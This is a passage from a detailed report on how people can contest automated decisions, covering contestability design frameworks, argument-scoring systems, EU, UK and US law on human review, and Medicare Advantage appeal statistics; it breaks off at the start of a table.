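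The person reviewing an appeal against a fine must have the power to cancel it. If the reviewer may only check that the number plate and the time are correct, he will confirm the fine however good the evidence against it is. Some of Amsterdam's software developers answer emails from the public, although the departments that use the software are responsible for its decisions.

Then she needs a reasoned reply. If the city writes only that her objection is unfounded, she doesn't know whether anyone looked at her delivery receipt or what to argue at the next level. In Amsterdam, a dispute can go from a civil servant to an internal committee, then to an ombudsperson and finally to a judge.

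If she wins, she needs a remedy. The city has to refund the fine and remove it from her record, or the same mistake may count against her later. For a benefit claimant, the remedy also has to come in time, since back payment is of limited use after an eviction.

Finally, the city should correct the system. One official said that if ten people make the same complaint, something may be wrong and someone should look into it. But only staff could use Amsterdam's system for reporting software faults, and the city had no way to retrain its models on the public's corrections. Without this last stage, every driver with a closed van has to appeal separately, as people with robodebt bills did in Australia.

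A good case fails if any of the first six stages fails. If each stage works for nine drivers in ten, and the failures are independent, only about 53% of the drivers who deserve a refund will get one (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

### Five features and six practices

*Contestable AI by Design* is the best-known attempt to say what developers should build. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and collected measures that might help people challenge an AI system. They sorted these into five features of the system and six practices for the people who develop and run it. The examples in the table apply the features to parking fines.

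| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second program, run by another organisation, checks each fine and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | The inspector can correct a misread plate or add that the driver was unloading |
| Explanations | The driver sees the photos, the rule and why the city thinks it applies |
| Human review and intervention requests | The driver, or someone acting for her, can ask a person to reconsider |
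| Tools for scrutiny | A residents' group can check which streets get the most wrong fines |

The first practice is to set safeguards before the system exists, such as a rule that a person must check every fine before it goes out. The second is to take an agonistic approach to the design, such as letting delivery drivers and residents argue about what counts as unloading. The third is to check quality during development, such as by testing the software on dirty number plates, and the fourth is to keep checking after deployment, such as by watching for new errors. The fifth is to plan how to limit the harm when something goes wrong, and the sixth is oversight by outsiders.

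The features mostly help with an individual challenge, while several of the practices could prevent one or make sure the city learns from it. Some of these measures are weaker than they look. A second program may make the same mistakes if it learned from similar data, and no program could detect the washing machine in photos that don't show it. Most of the papers behind the framework were theoretical. Alfrink and his co-authors call the framework preliminary and say it still needs testing in particular settings.

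### A film about rubbish

*Contestable Camera Cars* was a first test of this kind. The team used the framework to write a two-minute film about an imaginary car that uses cameras to find rubbish in the street, inspired by a real Amsterdam pilot. In the film, people feel spied on, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date, so some rubbish goes uncollected. Residents read an explanation, contact the city, and work out a response with an official. The city then labels the cars with their purpose, deletes personal data before sending the images on, has a person check them, and updates the model.

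The team showed the film to 17 Amsterdam officials who worked with AI and asked what would stand in the way of putting the design into practice. Nobody built the car, and no resident contested anything. The study can therefore show whether the framework helps designers imagine a contestable system and whether officials find the result plausible, but not whether such a system would correct mistakes. Ten of the 17 officials worked in innovation and research, so the interviews provide less evidence of how complaints staff would see it.

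The officials broadly liked the idea, but raised 13 difficulties. One said that the film assumes a very assertive citizen and an official with the time and commitment to listen. Several worried about unequal reporting. Richer neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and get better service than is fair. The real pilot was partly meant to correct this by looking for rubbish everywhere, but if the city adjusted the system whenever someone complained, the same neighbourhoods could regain their advantage.

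Money and contracts were another obstacle. When the city buys a service, the contract usually lasts three years, so officials who discover halfway through that they need more transparency have to wait for the next contract. One official compared the likely workload to that of freedom of information requests, on which staff were two years behind.

Sometimes the software only carries out a policy. If the city's rule is that unloading must be visible in the photos, the driver with the washing machine needs the city to change the rule, not the software. Officials also pointed out that when a newly elected council changes its policy, nobody routinely updates the code that carries out the old one.

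The team used the interviews to develop a model with five feedback loops. In three of them, people can contest a decision, the design of the software or the policy behind it. In the other two, the city looks at all the disputes together and uses them to correct the software or the policy. Amsterdam had put most of its effort into individual appeals and public involvement in design. The last two loops were underdeveloped, although they are the ones that could help drivers who never appeal.

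### Disputing one argument at a time

Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, represents a case as a graph of separate arguments, showing which ones support or attack others. A person can then dispute a single argument and see how much the conclusion depends on it. This is more exact than an appeal letter, which usually mixes several arguments, so an official can answer the weakest and ignore the rest.

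In some versions, each argument also has a score between 0 and 1. One set of rules for calculating with these scores is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. If two arguments of strength *x* and *y* support the same claim, their combined strength is 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), and attacks combine in the same way. Let *v* be the claim's starting score, *s* the combined strength of its supports and *a* the combined strength of its attacks. If the supports are at least as strong as the attacks, the claim's new score is

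$$v + (1 - v)(s - a)$$

and if the attacks are stronger, it is

$$v - v(a - s)$$

Take the claim "investigate this person", which a benefits agency's program starts at 0.5. The agency investigates anyone who scores 0.7 or more. A deposit in the woman's bank account suggests undeclared income, and this argument supports the claim with a strength of 0.8:

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$$

She replies that the deposit was a friend repaying a loan, and sends the loan agreement. Her reply has a score of 0.9 and attacks the argument about income, which drops to

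$$0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.08$$

The claim therefore falls to

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.54$$

and the agency leaves her alone. An official who still wants to investigate has to say what is wrong with the loan agreement or find another argument.

But the result depends heavily on who sets the starting scores. With the other numbers unchanged, her reply needs a score above 0.5 to bring the claim below 0.7. If the agency gives every document from a claimant a score of 0.5, she can't escape investigation by explaining the deposit, however good her explanation is. The claim's starting score matters even more. If it were 0.7, completely defeating the argument about income would only bring the claim back to 0.7, and she would still face an investigation.

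How the program divides up the evidence also affects the result. Suppose it lists the deposit as two arguments, one from her bank statement and one from a data-matching report, and her reply attacks only the first. The second still has a strength of 0.8, so the two together have a strength of 0.816 and the claim stays at 0.91. Her reply makes almost no difference, even though it refutes the only evidence against her.

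For a long time, people had to build such graphs by hand. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models write the arguments and link them to the text they come from, while a separate program calculates the result. In the paper's example, a program recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. If the doctor adds that the patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe, the recommendation can change. This is close to evaluative AI, except that the person edits the reasoning as well as reading the evidence.

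The calculation would give the same result every time, but it can't correct an argument that the language model has misread from a file. Vasileiou and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a test. Their open questions include whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in a graph, and whether checking the graph takes longer than doing the work without it. A claimant without a lawyer may find a graph harder to use than a letter.

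### Who decides when the engine picks the winner?

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a system for labelling industrial data at companies that make heating and cooling equipment, where a wrong label on a sensor can send a technician to repair the wrong part. AI agents write arguments for and against each possible label. A data steward, the employee responsible for the labels, can accept, reject, change or add arguments. A scoring engine then selects the label with the highest score, but the company's catalogue changes only when the steward authorises the change.

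In one invented example, a machine's fault must be labelled as either a drifting sensor or a loose linkage on a damper, the flap that controls airflow. The sensor initially scores higher, at 0.907 to the linkage's 0.839. The steward rejects one argument for the sensor because it relies on a service bulletin that doesn't cover this machine's serial number. She also adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor didn't help. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, and the linkage now has the higher score.

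The steward formally has the final say, because she can withhold her authorisation. But Akhtar and Freeman give her no way to choose a label directly. If she disagrees with the engine, she has to edit the arguments until the label she wants scores highest. This may not be difficult, because every argument she adds starts at 0.85. In a second example, two labels are almost tied at 0.045 and 0.044, and the lower one is correct according to the equipment manual, so a steward in a hurry would approve the wrong label. Rejecting one argument against the correct label raises its score to 0.821, and adding one in its favour raises it to 1.758. With edits like these, a determined steward could probably make most labels score highest.

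The developers also have considerable influence, because they chose the 0.85 and the number that sets how strongly arguments affect one another. In the working version, the AI agent that writes an argument also sets its starting score. Under the scoring rule, which differs from DF-QuAD, an argument that starts at 0 rises to 0.5 if no other argument supports or attacks it, so even a worthless argument carries some weight in the scoring. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that adding or removing an argument can matter more than a modest change in its score.

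One argument for letting the engine choose is that it follows Dawes's advice to have people pick out what matters and a formula combine it. This makes sense for a broken machine, because a repair will eventually show who was right. But Akhtar and Freeman used invented cases and have not measured whether their system makes labels more accurate. For a question about values, Kahneman's protocol is a better model, because a person's judgement comes last.

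A company could let the steward choose the label herself and record her reason whenever she departs from the score. Research on overrides suggests this might make some labels worse, but the record would accurately show who chose them. Under the present design, a steward who is sure of the answer may add an argument she doesn't find important just to change the total.

Only employees can contest anything in this system, which is reasonable for decisions about an air conditioner. If a benefits agency used the same design, a caseworker could dispute any argument in a claimant's file, but the claimant would never see those arguments.

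### A score for contestability

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Contestability Assessment Scale, which scores a system's contestability from 0 to 1. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about its own system, covering eight properties. The paper applies the scale to three generic examples: software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays, a bank's automated loan decisions and a news site's recommendations.

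| Property | Weight | X-rays | Loans | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
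| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.376 |

The figures in the table are the sums of Moreira and colleagues' own rows, which differ from their printed totals of 0.44 for loans and 0.32 for news. The order is the same either way. It is strange that the X-ray software comes first, since patients have no way to contest its results, while the loan system scores lower even though applicants can at least appeal.

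Only two of the eight properties, openness and ease, directly measure whether people can challenge a decision, and together they carry 0.19 of the weight. A system that allowed no challenges could therefore score 0.81 with perfect scores on the other six. Explainability gets the largest weight because the team thinks other properties depend on it. This may be true, but adding the scores lets a good explanation offset the lack of an appeal, even though the explanation was supposed to make an appeal possible.

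The scale also leaves out results. The paper's formal definition of contestability sensibly includes the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often, but the questionnaire omits it. An organisation gets a point for publishing statistics on past appeals, whatever they show, and another for giving clear timelines, even if the time allowed is a year.

Such a scale invites box-ticking. A bank could gain several points for ease by translating its appeals page, announcing a timetable and promising not to punish people who complain, without giving its reviewers the power to reverse a refusal. Some of the scoring is also loose. The paper's definition of safeguards includes a guarantee against retaliation. It says the loan system has no explicit guarantee of this kind, but still gives the system full marks for safeguards.

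The questions are more useful than the total. They cover whether appeals are free, whether people with disabilities can use them, whether there is a higher level of appeal and whether people learn what their challenge changed. A bank that answered no to any of these would know what to fix. If it also needs a single number, it could report its lowest score on any stage of a challenge, because doing better at other stages wouldn't raise it.

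### What people want when they object

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes for short stays. By contrast, Moreira and colleagues chose their criteria from research papers, and the camera-car interviews were with officials. The 21 participants considered a model that Amsterdam had designed to estimate how likely it was that the owner of a reported address was renting it to tourists illegally. Each participant imagined that the model had flagged their home, and said what they would contest, how they would do it and what information they would need.

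Their answers fell into three groups. First, they wanted help understanding the decision, including a chance to discuss it with officials and outsiders and information on how to put things right. Second, they wanted support in challenging it, both from the city and from other people in the same position. Third, they wanted to know who was responsible for what in the city administration. An automatic explanation would meet only part of the first need. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contestability requires cooperation between citizens, officials and third parties such as legal advisers, and that an individual appeal is not enough.

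The model never went into use, so nobody in the study faced a real accusation. People with a home to let are also likely to have more money and confidence than many benefit claimants, yet even they asked for help. Naveena Karusala and colleagues reported in 2024 on people with real disputes over land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Many faced serious barriers to contesting decisions and relied on charity workers or lawyers to overcome them. The free service that objects to Dutch parking fines helps drivers in a similar way.

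In a 2022 conjoint experiment by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, participants chose repeatedly between review processes that differed in who carried them out, whether the person affected could take part and how long they took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. These preferences can conflict, since a conversation with every driver would slow the reviews down for all of them. A city could let people send in their evidence and keep conversations for cases that the documents don't settle.

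A better way to appeal may not make people feel better about the decision. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation. None of them made users see the decisions as fairer, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. Many users also had broader objections, including to the system's inconsistency and its use of automation. But an appeal can correct a mistake and still leave people dissatisfied, so these feelings are a poor measure of whether it works.

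## What does the law require of human review?

A driver can appeal against a parking fine whether an inspector or a computer issued it. Laws on automated decisions give people extra rights, but many apply only if humans had little or no part in the decision. Lawmakers therefore have to settle how much human involvement exempts a decision from these laws, and what people can demand when the laws apply.

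Suppose a lender's software scores loan applications and proposes a result for each, and a manager approves one every 18 seconds. She can open any application and change any result. An applicant who is refused may be able to demand a fresh review if the law treats the software as having decided, but possibly not if it treats the manager as having decided.

### When does a decision count as automated?

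The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or a benefit is significant enough. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

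The EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would have let an organisation avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". Under their guidelines, finalised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a tool's results without influencing them.

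The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA answered only in general terms because it regarded the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender did not know how the score worked.

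The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the article therefore applies without anyone having to invoke it. A lender that automates decisions without a valid exception breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

The judges did not define "draws strongly". Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, highlights their remark that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". This remark is more useful than an overall rate of agreement between staff and the score because it concerns only people with low scores. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff have stopped judging. A lender can check how many low scorers got a loan anyway, and what other information its staff used.

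On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far for automated decisions, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. It found a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine did not depend on any of the points above. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, which worked on the case with the Dutch one, the system blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn anything through Uber. The decision came about six years after a French human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

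Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber plans to appeal the finding and maintains that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute decisions. If a court accepts that people reviewed these deactivations, it will have to decide whether their reviews were good enough.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what these employees knew or were qualified to judge. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs evidence that the review was more than symbolic. Unlike a log of clicks, a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the system's score would help to show this.

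### The British and American tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

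Although the British test is close to the European one, a British lender can automate its refusals on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it offers certain safeguards. An EU lender needs one of the three exceptions. In Britain, something like the old prohibition remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

California gives the most precise definition. Its privacy agency has written rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she has to meet three conditions:

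1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight needs. They don't explicitly require time for review, but nobody can analyse an application without it. They also don't explicitly rule out penalties for disagreeing, but a lender that threatened to dismiss the manager for departing from the score, as NaviHealth reportedly did with its staff, would have trouble showing that she had authority to act on her own analysis.

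Some California legislators want stricter rules for employers. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a bill known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 947 the following year. As introduced, the bill would bar employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would require a person to look for other evidence that supports the software's findings. A manager who only rereads the score would not meet that standard, even if she understands it.

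Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI law, covers tools that materially influence an important decision, so a lender cannot avoid the law just by having a person approve the result. Human review comes later, when someone challenges an unfavourable decision.

### Two hundred scores an hour

The table applies the four tests to the manager.

| Law | What makes human involvement count | The manager at 18 seconds per case | What follows if it doesn't count |
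|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Authority, competence and real consideration of the data, without drawing strongly on the score | Probably doesn't count | The lender needs one of three exceptions |
| UK: 2025 Act | "Meaningful" involvement | Probably doesn't count | Usually lawful with safeguards |
| California: privacy rules | Understanding, analysis and authority | Probably fails on analysis | Notice, and an opt-out or an appeal |
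| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Irrelevant if the tool materially influences the decision | The law applies anyway | Not applicable |

The answers are only probable because very different ways of working can produce the same 18-second average. Suppose 180 of the 200 results are approvals of applicants with excellent scores, and the manager spends five seconds on each. That takes 15 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes for the 20 proposed refusals, or more than two minutes each. If she opens those 20 applications, reads them and changes four of the results, she may well have decided them. If she instead spends 18 seconds on every case and never changes a refusal, she almost certainly hasn't decided the refusals.

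The manager's authority to change any result is not enough under the European or Californian test. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the SCHUFA judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but follow the score almost every time. On this reading, the manager's involvement makes no difference unless she sometimes decides against the score.

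Suppose the lender hires more staff, and the manager now spends ten minutes on each application. Her review then meets the threshold, so Article 22 no longer applies to her decisions, and an applicant loses his right under it to have a person look at the case again. Yet she can still make a mistake, as the caseworker did after an hour with the housing claim. A public body's decisions can usually be appealed in some other way, but a private lender's may not be.

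The threshold also gives an organisation an incentive to add just enough human involvement to escape the rules, which is one of Green's objections to policies limited to "solely" automated decisions. Colorado's approach avoids this problem because the applicant's rights don't depend on how much work the manager put into the decision.

### Oversight when a person does decide

The EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision with a tool's help. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including most credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people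 from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border authorities.

Article 14 sets no maximum pace for human review. A developer could build a screen that displays every relevant fact, and the lender could still expect the manager to review 200 cases an hour. A separate article requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could argue that support includes time, but the Act does not state this explicitly.

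These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of changes to the AI Act, which Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) dates to 29 June 2026. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

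### What can the applicant demand?

If the lender's refusal counts as automated under the GDPR, and the lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a person to step in, give his own view and contest the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. The lender normally has to tell him within a month what it has done about his request, but it can take two more months if the request is complicated. It does not have to change its decision. If a law authorised the automated decision, the safeguards depend on that law.

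The applicant also needs to know what to contest. The GDPR entitles him to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. People argued for years about what that phrase means, and the Court of Justice ruled on its meaning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested she might not pay.

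The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

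That is a counterfactual explanation, which can hide an error such as the stranger's debt in the electrician's file. But the GDPR also gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them, so with both the explanation and his file, the electrician could find the debt and see whether it affected the decision. He would need to ask for both, and few organisations are likely to suggest this in a letter of refusal.

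Organisations often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret, as SCHUFA did. The court ruled that they cannot make that decision alone. If the credit agency thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's. The applicant still has to wait, and may have to start a case before anyone independent looks at the method.

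Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies even when the decision was not solely automated. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can require the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is especially useful to an applicant the manager refused, because the lender would have to explain the manager's part as well as the software's. But Article 86 does not include a right to a new decision.

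Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules for high-risk systems. However, the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

In the United Kingdom, a lender that refuses an applicant by solely automated means must give the applicant information about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. These safeguards resemble the European ones. The main loss for British applicants is that they can no longer object to the automation itself, unless the decision used sensitive data or relied on an excluded legal ground.

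California gives people more say before a decision is made. A business covered by the rules must tell applicants that it plans to use automated decision-making technology, and they can generally opt out. They can also ask later how the technology worked and how the business used its output in their case. But the business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers the information they send, and has the authority to overturn the decision.

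Under this human-appeal exception, the lender could leave the manager approving 200 scores an hour, employ one careful reviewer for appeals, and offer no opt-out. Suppose 1,000 applicants a week are refused, 100 of them wrongly, and one in ten appeals whether or not the refusal was wrong. The reviewer would see about ten of the wrong refusals, so even if she corrected them all, about 90 would remain. A person who reviewed every refusal beforehand would have a chance to catch all 100, but at ten times the cost. How well the exception protects applicants therefore depends heavily on how many appeal and how often they succeed.

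Colorado's law lets a person ask for "meaningful human review" after an unfavourable decision, but the business only has to provide it to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". A review that takes half an hour of a $40-an-hour employee's time costs $20. That is trivial beside a mortgage, but a company might argue that it is unreasonable for an insurance policy that earns it $15 a year. The limit could keep costs sensible for minor decisions. But an applicant can be seriously harmed by losing a policy that earns the company little, and a business with thousands of wrong refusals could claim that reviewing them all is too expensive. A fairer measure would compare the cost of a review with what the applicant stands to lose.

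Nobody has tested the phrase yet, because the law only takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Rewriting Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The article would state that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the three exceptional cases, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, keeps this wording.

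The Commission's text would keep the same list of exceptions but widen the one for contracts. At present, a lender has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, and this test is narrow under the 2018 guidelines. They give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, who may be unable in practice to shortlist by hand. A lender with ten applications a day would find it much harder to claim necessity, because its staff could easily read them. Under the Commission's text, automation could be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", so the small lender would have a much better case.

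The change from a prohibition to a permission could also matter, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for abandoning the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection regulators also objected to the new Article 22 in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026.

The Council then changed its draft several times. Its February text dropped the Commission's amendment, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports with approval. In April the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) presented a compromise that kept the prohibition in the article but put part of the Commission's idea in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law. According to the recital, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a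 person could have made it.

Recitals are not binding, but they can change how judges read the binding text. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), from Truth on the Market, a blog that favours lighter regulation, argues that moving reforms into recitals makes the reforms too weak. Someone who opposes the reforms would worry that they are still too strong there. The Court of Justice consulted a recital when it interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case, so the small lender could cite a recital containing the reforms. Its position would be stronger than it is today, though weaker than under the Commission's text.

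The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) later reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. The two bodies still have to agree on a final text, so the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply as of December 2026.

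Another part of the package could affect contestation just as much. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might have used this wording to turn away a claimant who asked for her file to prepare an appeal, because she is trying to protect her benefit rather than her data. The Council's version is safer for her because the organisation must demonstrate an abusive intention. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), one example is sending many near-identical requests with the sole aim of causing harm. But an earlier May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) also treated a request as abusive if its purpose was to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An agency could use that phrase against a claimant who wants her file because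 she is about to take the agency to court.

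## Who contests, and does it correct errors?

A right to contest corrects only the errors that somebody challenges, and most people who could contest a decision never do. American health insurance provides one of the largest records of this. Medicare, the public scheme mainly for people over 65, lets private insurers provide its benefits through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per patient, so an insurer can increase its profit by refusing treatment. For many expensive treatments, the doctor must first ask the insurer for approval, called prior authorisation.

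KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a success rate of 67% for 2025. This is not comparable with the much higher earlier figure, because it leaves out urgent requests and covers only six large insurers. Those insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted each insurer's rate by its membership.

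Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One grants 90% of its 900 appeals, and the other grants 40% of its 100. Together they grant 85% of appeals, but the average of their rates weighted by membership is 65%. Something like this may have happened here, since Kaiser Permanente granted only 40% of appeals in 2025 and had received very few the year before.

Neither set of figures separates refusals that involved AI from the rest. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse using AI. Until insurers report this, the available figures can show how people respond to refusals in general, but not whether AI makes wrong refusals more common.

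### What the other 88.5% could hide

Of every 1,000 refusals in 2024, about 115 went to appeal. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. These outcomes don't show how many of the other 885 refusals were wrong.

Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *s* the share of appeals that succeed. If every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of all refusals that were wrong, *w*, must lie between two limits:

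$$a s \leq w \leq a s + (1-a)$$

With *a* = 0.115 and *s* = 0.807, the true share lies between 9.3%, if everyone who accepted a refusal was rightly refused, and 97.8%, if they were all wrongly refused.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed may be wrong less often. Applying the 80.7% to all 4.1 million refusals, which gives 3.3 million wrong refusals, may therefore overstate the number of errors. Some of the worst mistakes may also affect patients who are too ill to appeal.

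A high success rate doesn't show that an appeal system works well either. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and rightly grant 90 of them, a success rate of 90%. If the first insurer wrongly refused 95 requests and the second wrongly refused 600, five of the first insurer's patients and 510 of the second's are still without treatment they should have had.

Some American bills would penalise insurers that lose too many appeals. An insurer could avoid the penalty by making fewer wrong refusals, but also by upholding more of them on appeal. Medicare Advantage has some protection against this because every refusal the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

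### Checking refusals at random

Measuring how many refusals are wrong requires checking a sample that includes refusals nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes such a check. Coding experts, with doctors where necessary, examined 247 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13.3% of refused requests met Medicare's rules (margin of error 8.9% to 19.3%).

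Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about one in five of these wrong refusals. They reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed, but most patients with a good case apparently never appealed. Even when an appeal succeeded, approval could come late. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for an insurer to approve a scan that her doctors needed to plan treatment.

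AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 (ThinkAdvisor, *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials*, 2022). A high approval rate means fewer patients face a refusal, but it doesn't make the refusals more accurate. The inspector general calculated that wrong refusals at these insurers would total about 85,000 a year if the weekly number stayed the same. Some of these refusals may have been lawful, however, because Medicare's guidance was unclear about when insurers could add their own criteria.

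The sample also casts doubt on the assumption that every reversed refusal was wrong. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than eight in ten appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all refusals. But the inspector general estimated that only 2.8% of refusals were both wrong and reversed. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of insurers and different periods, but many successful appeals may have concerned refusals that were reasonable at the time, for example because the doctor had left out a document. If so, even the lower limit of 9.3% is too high.

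### Why insurers give way

The inspector general returned to the subject in 2026 with data on care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the results for three kinds of care. The last column of the table uses the formula above.

| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals that could be wrong |
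|---|---|---|---|---|
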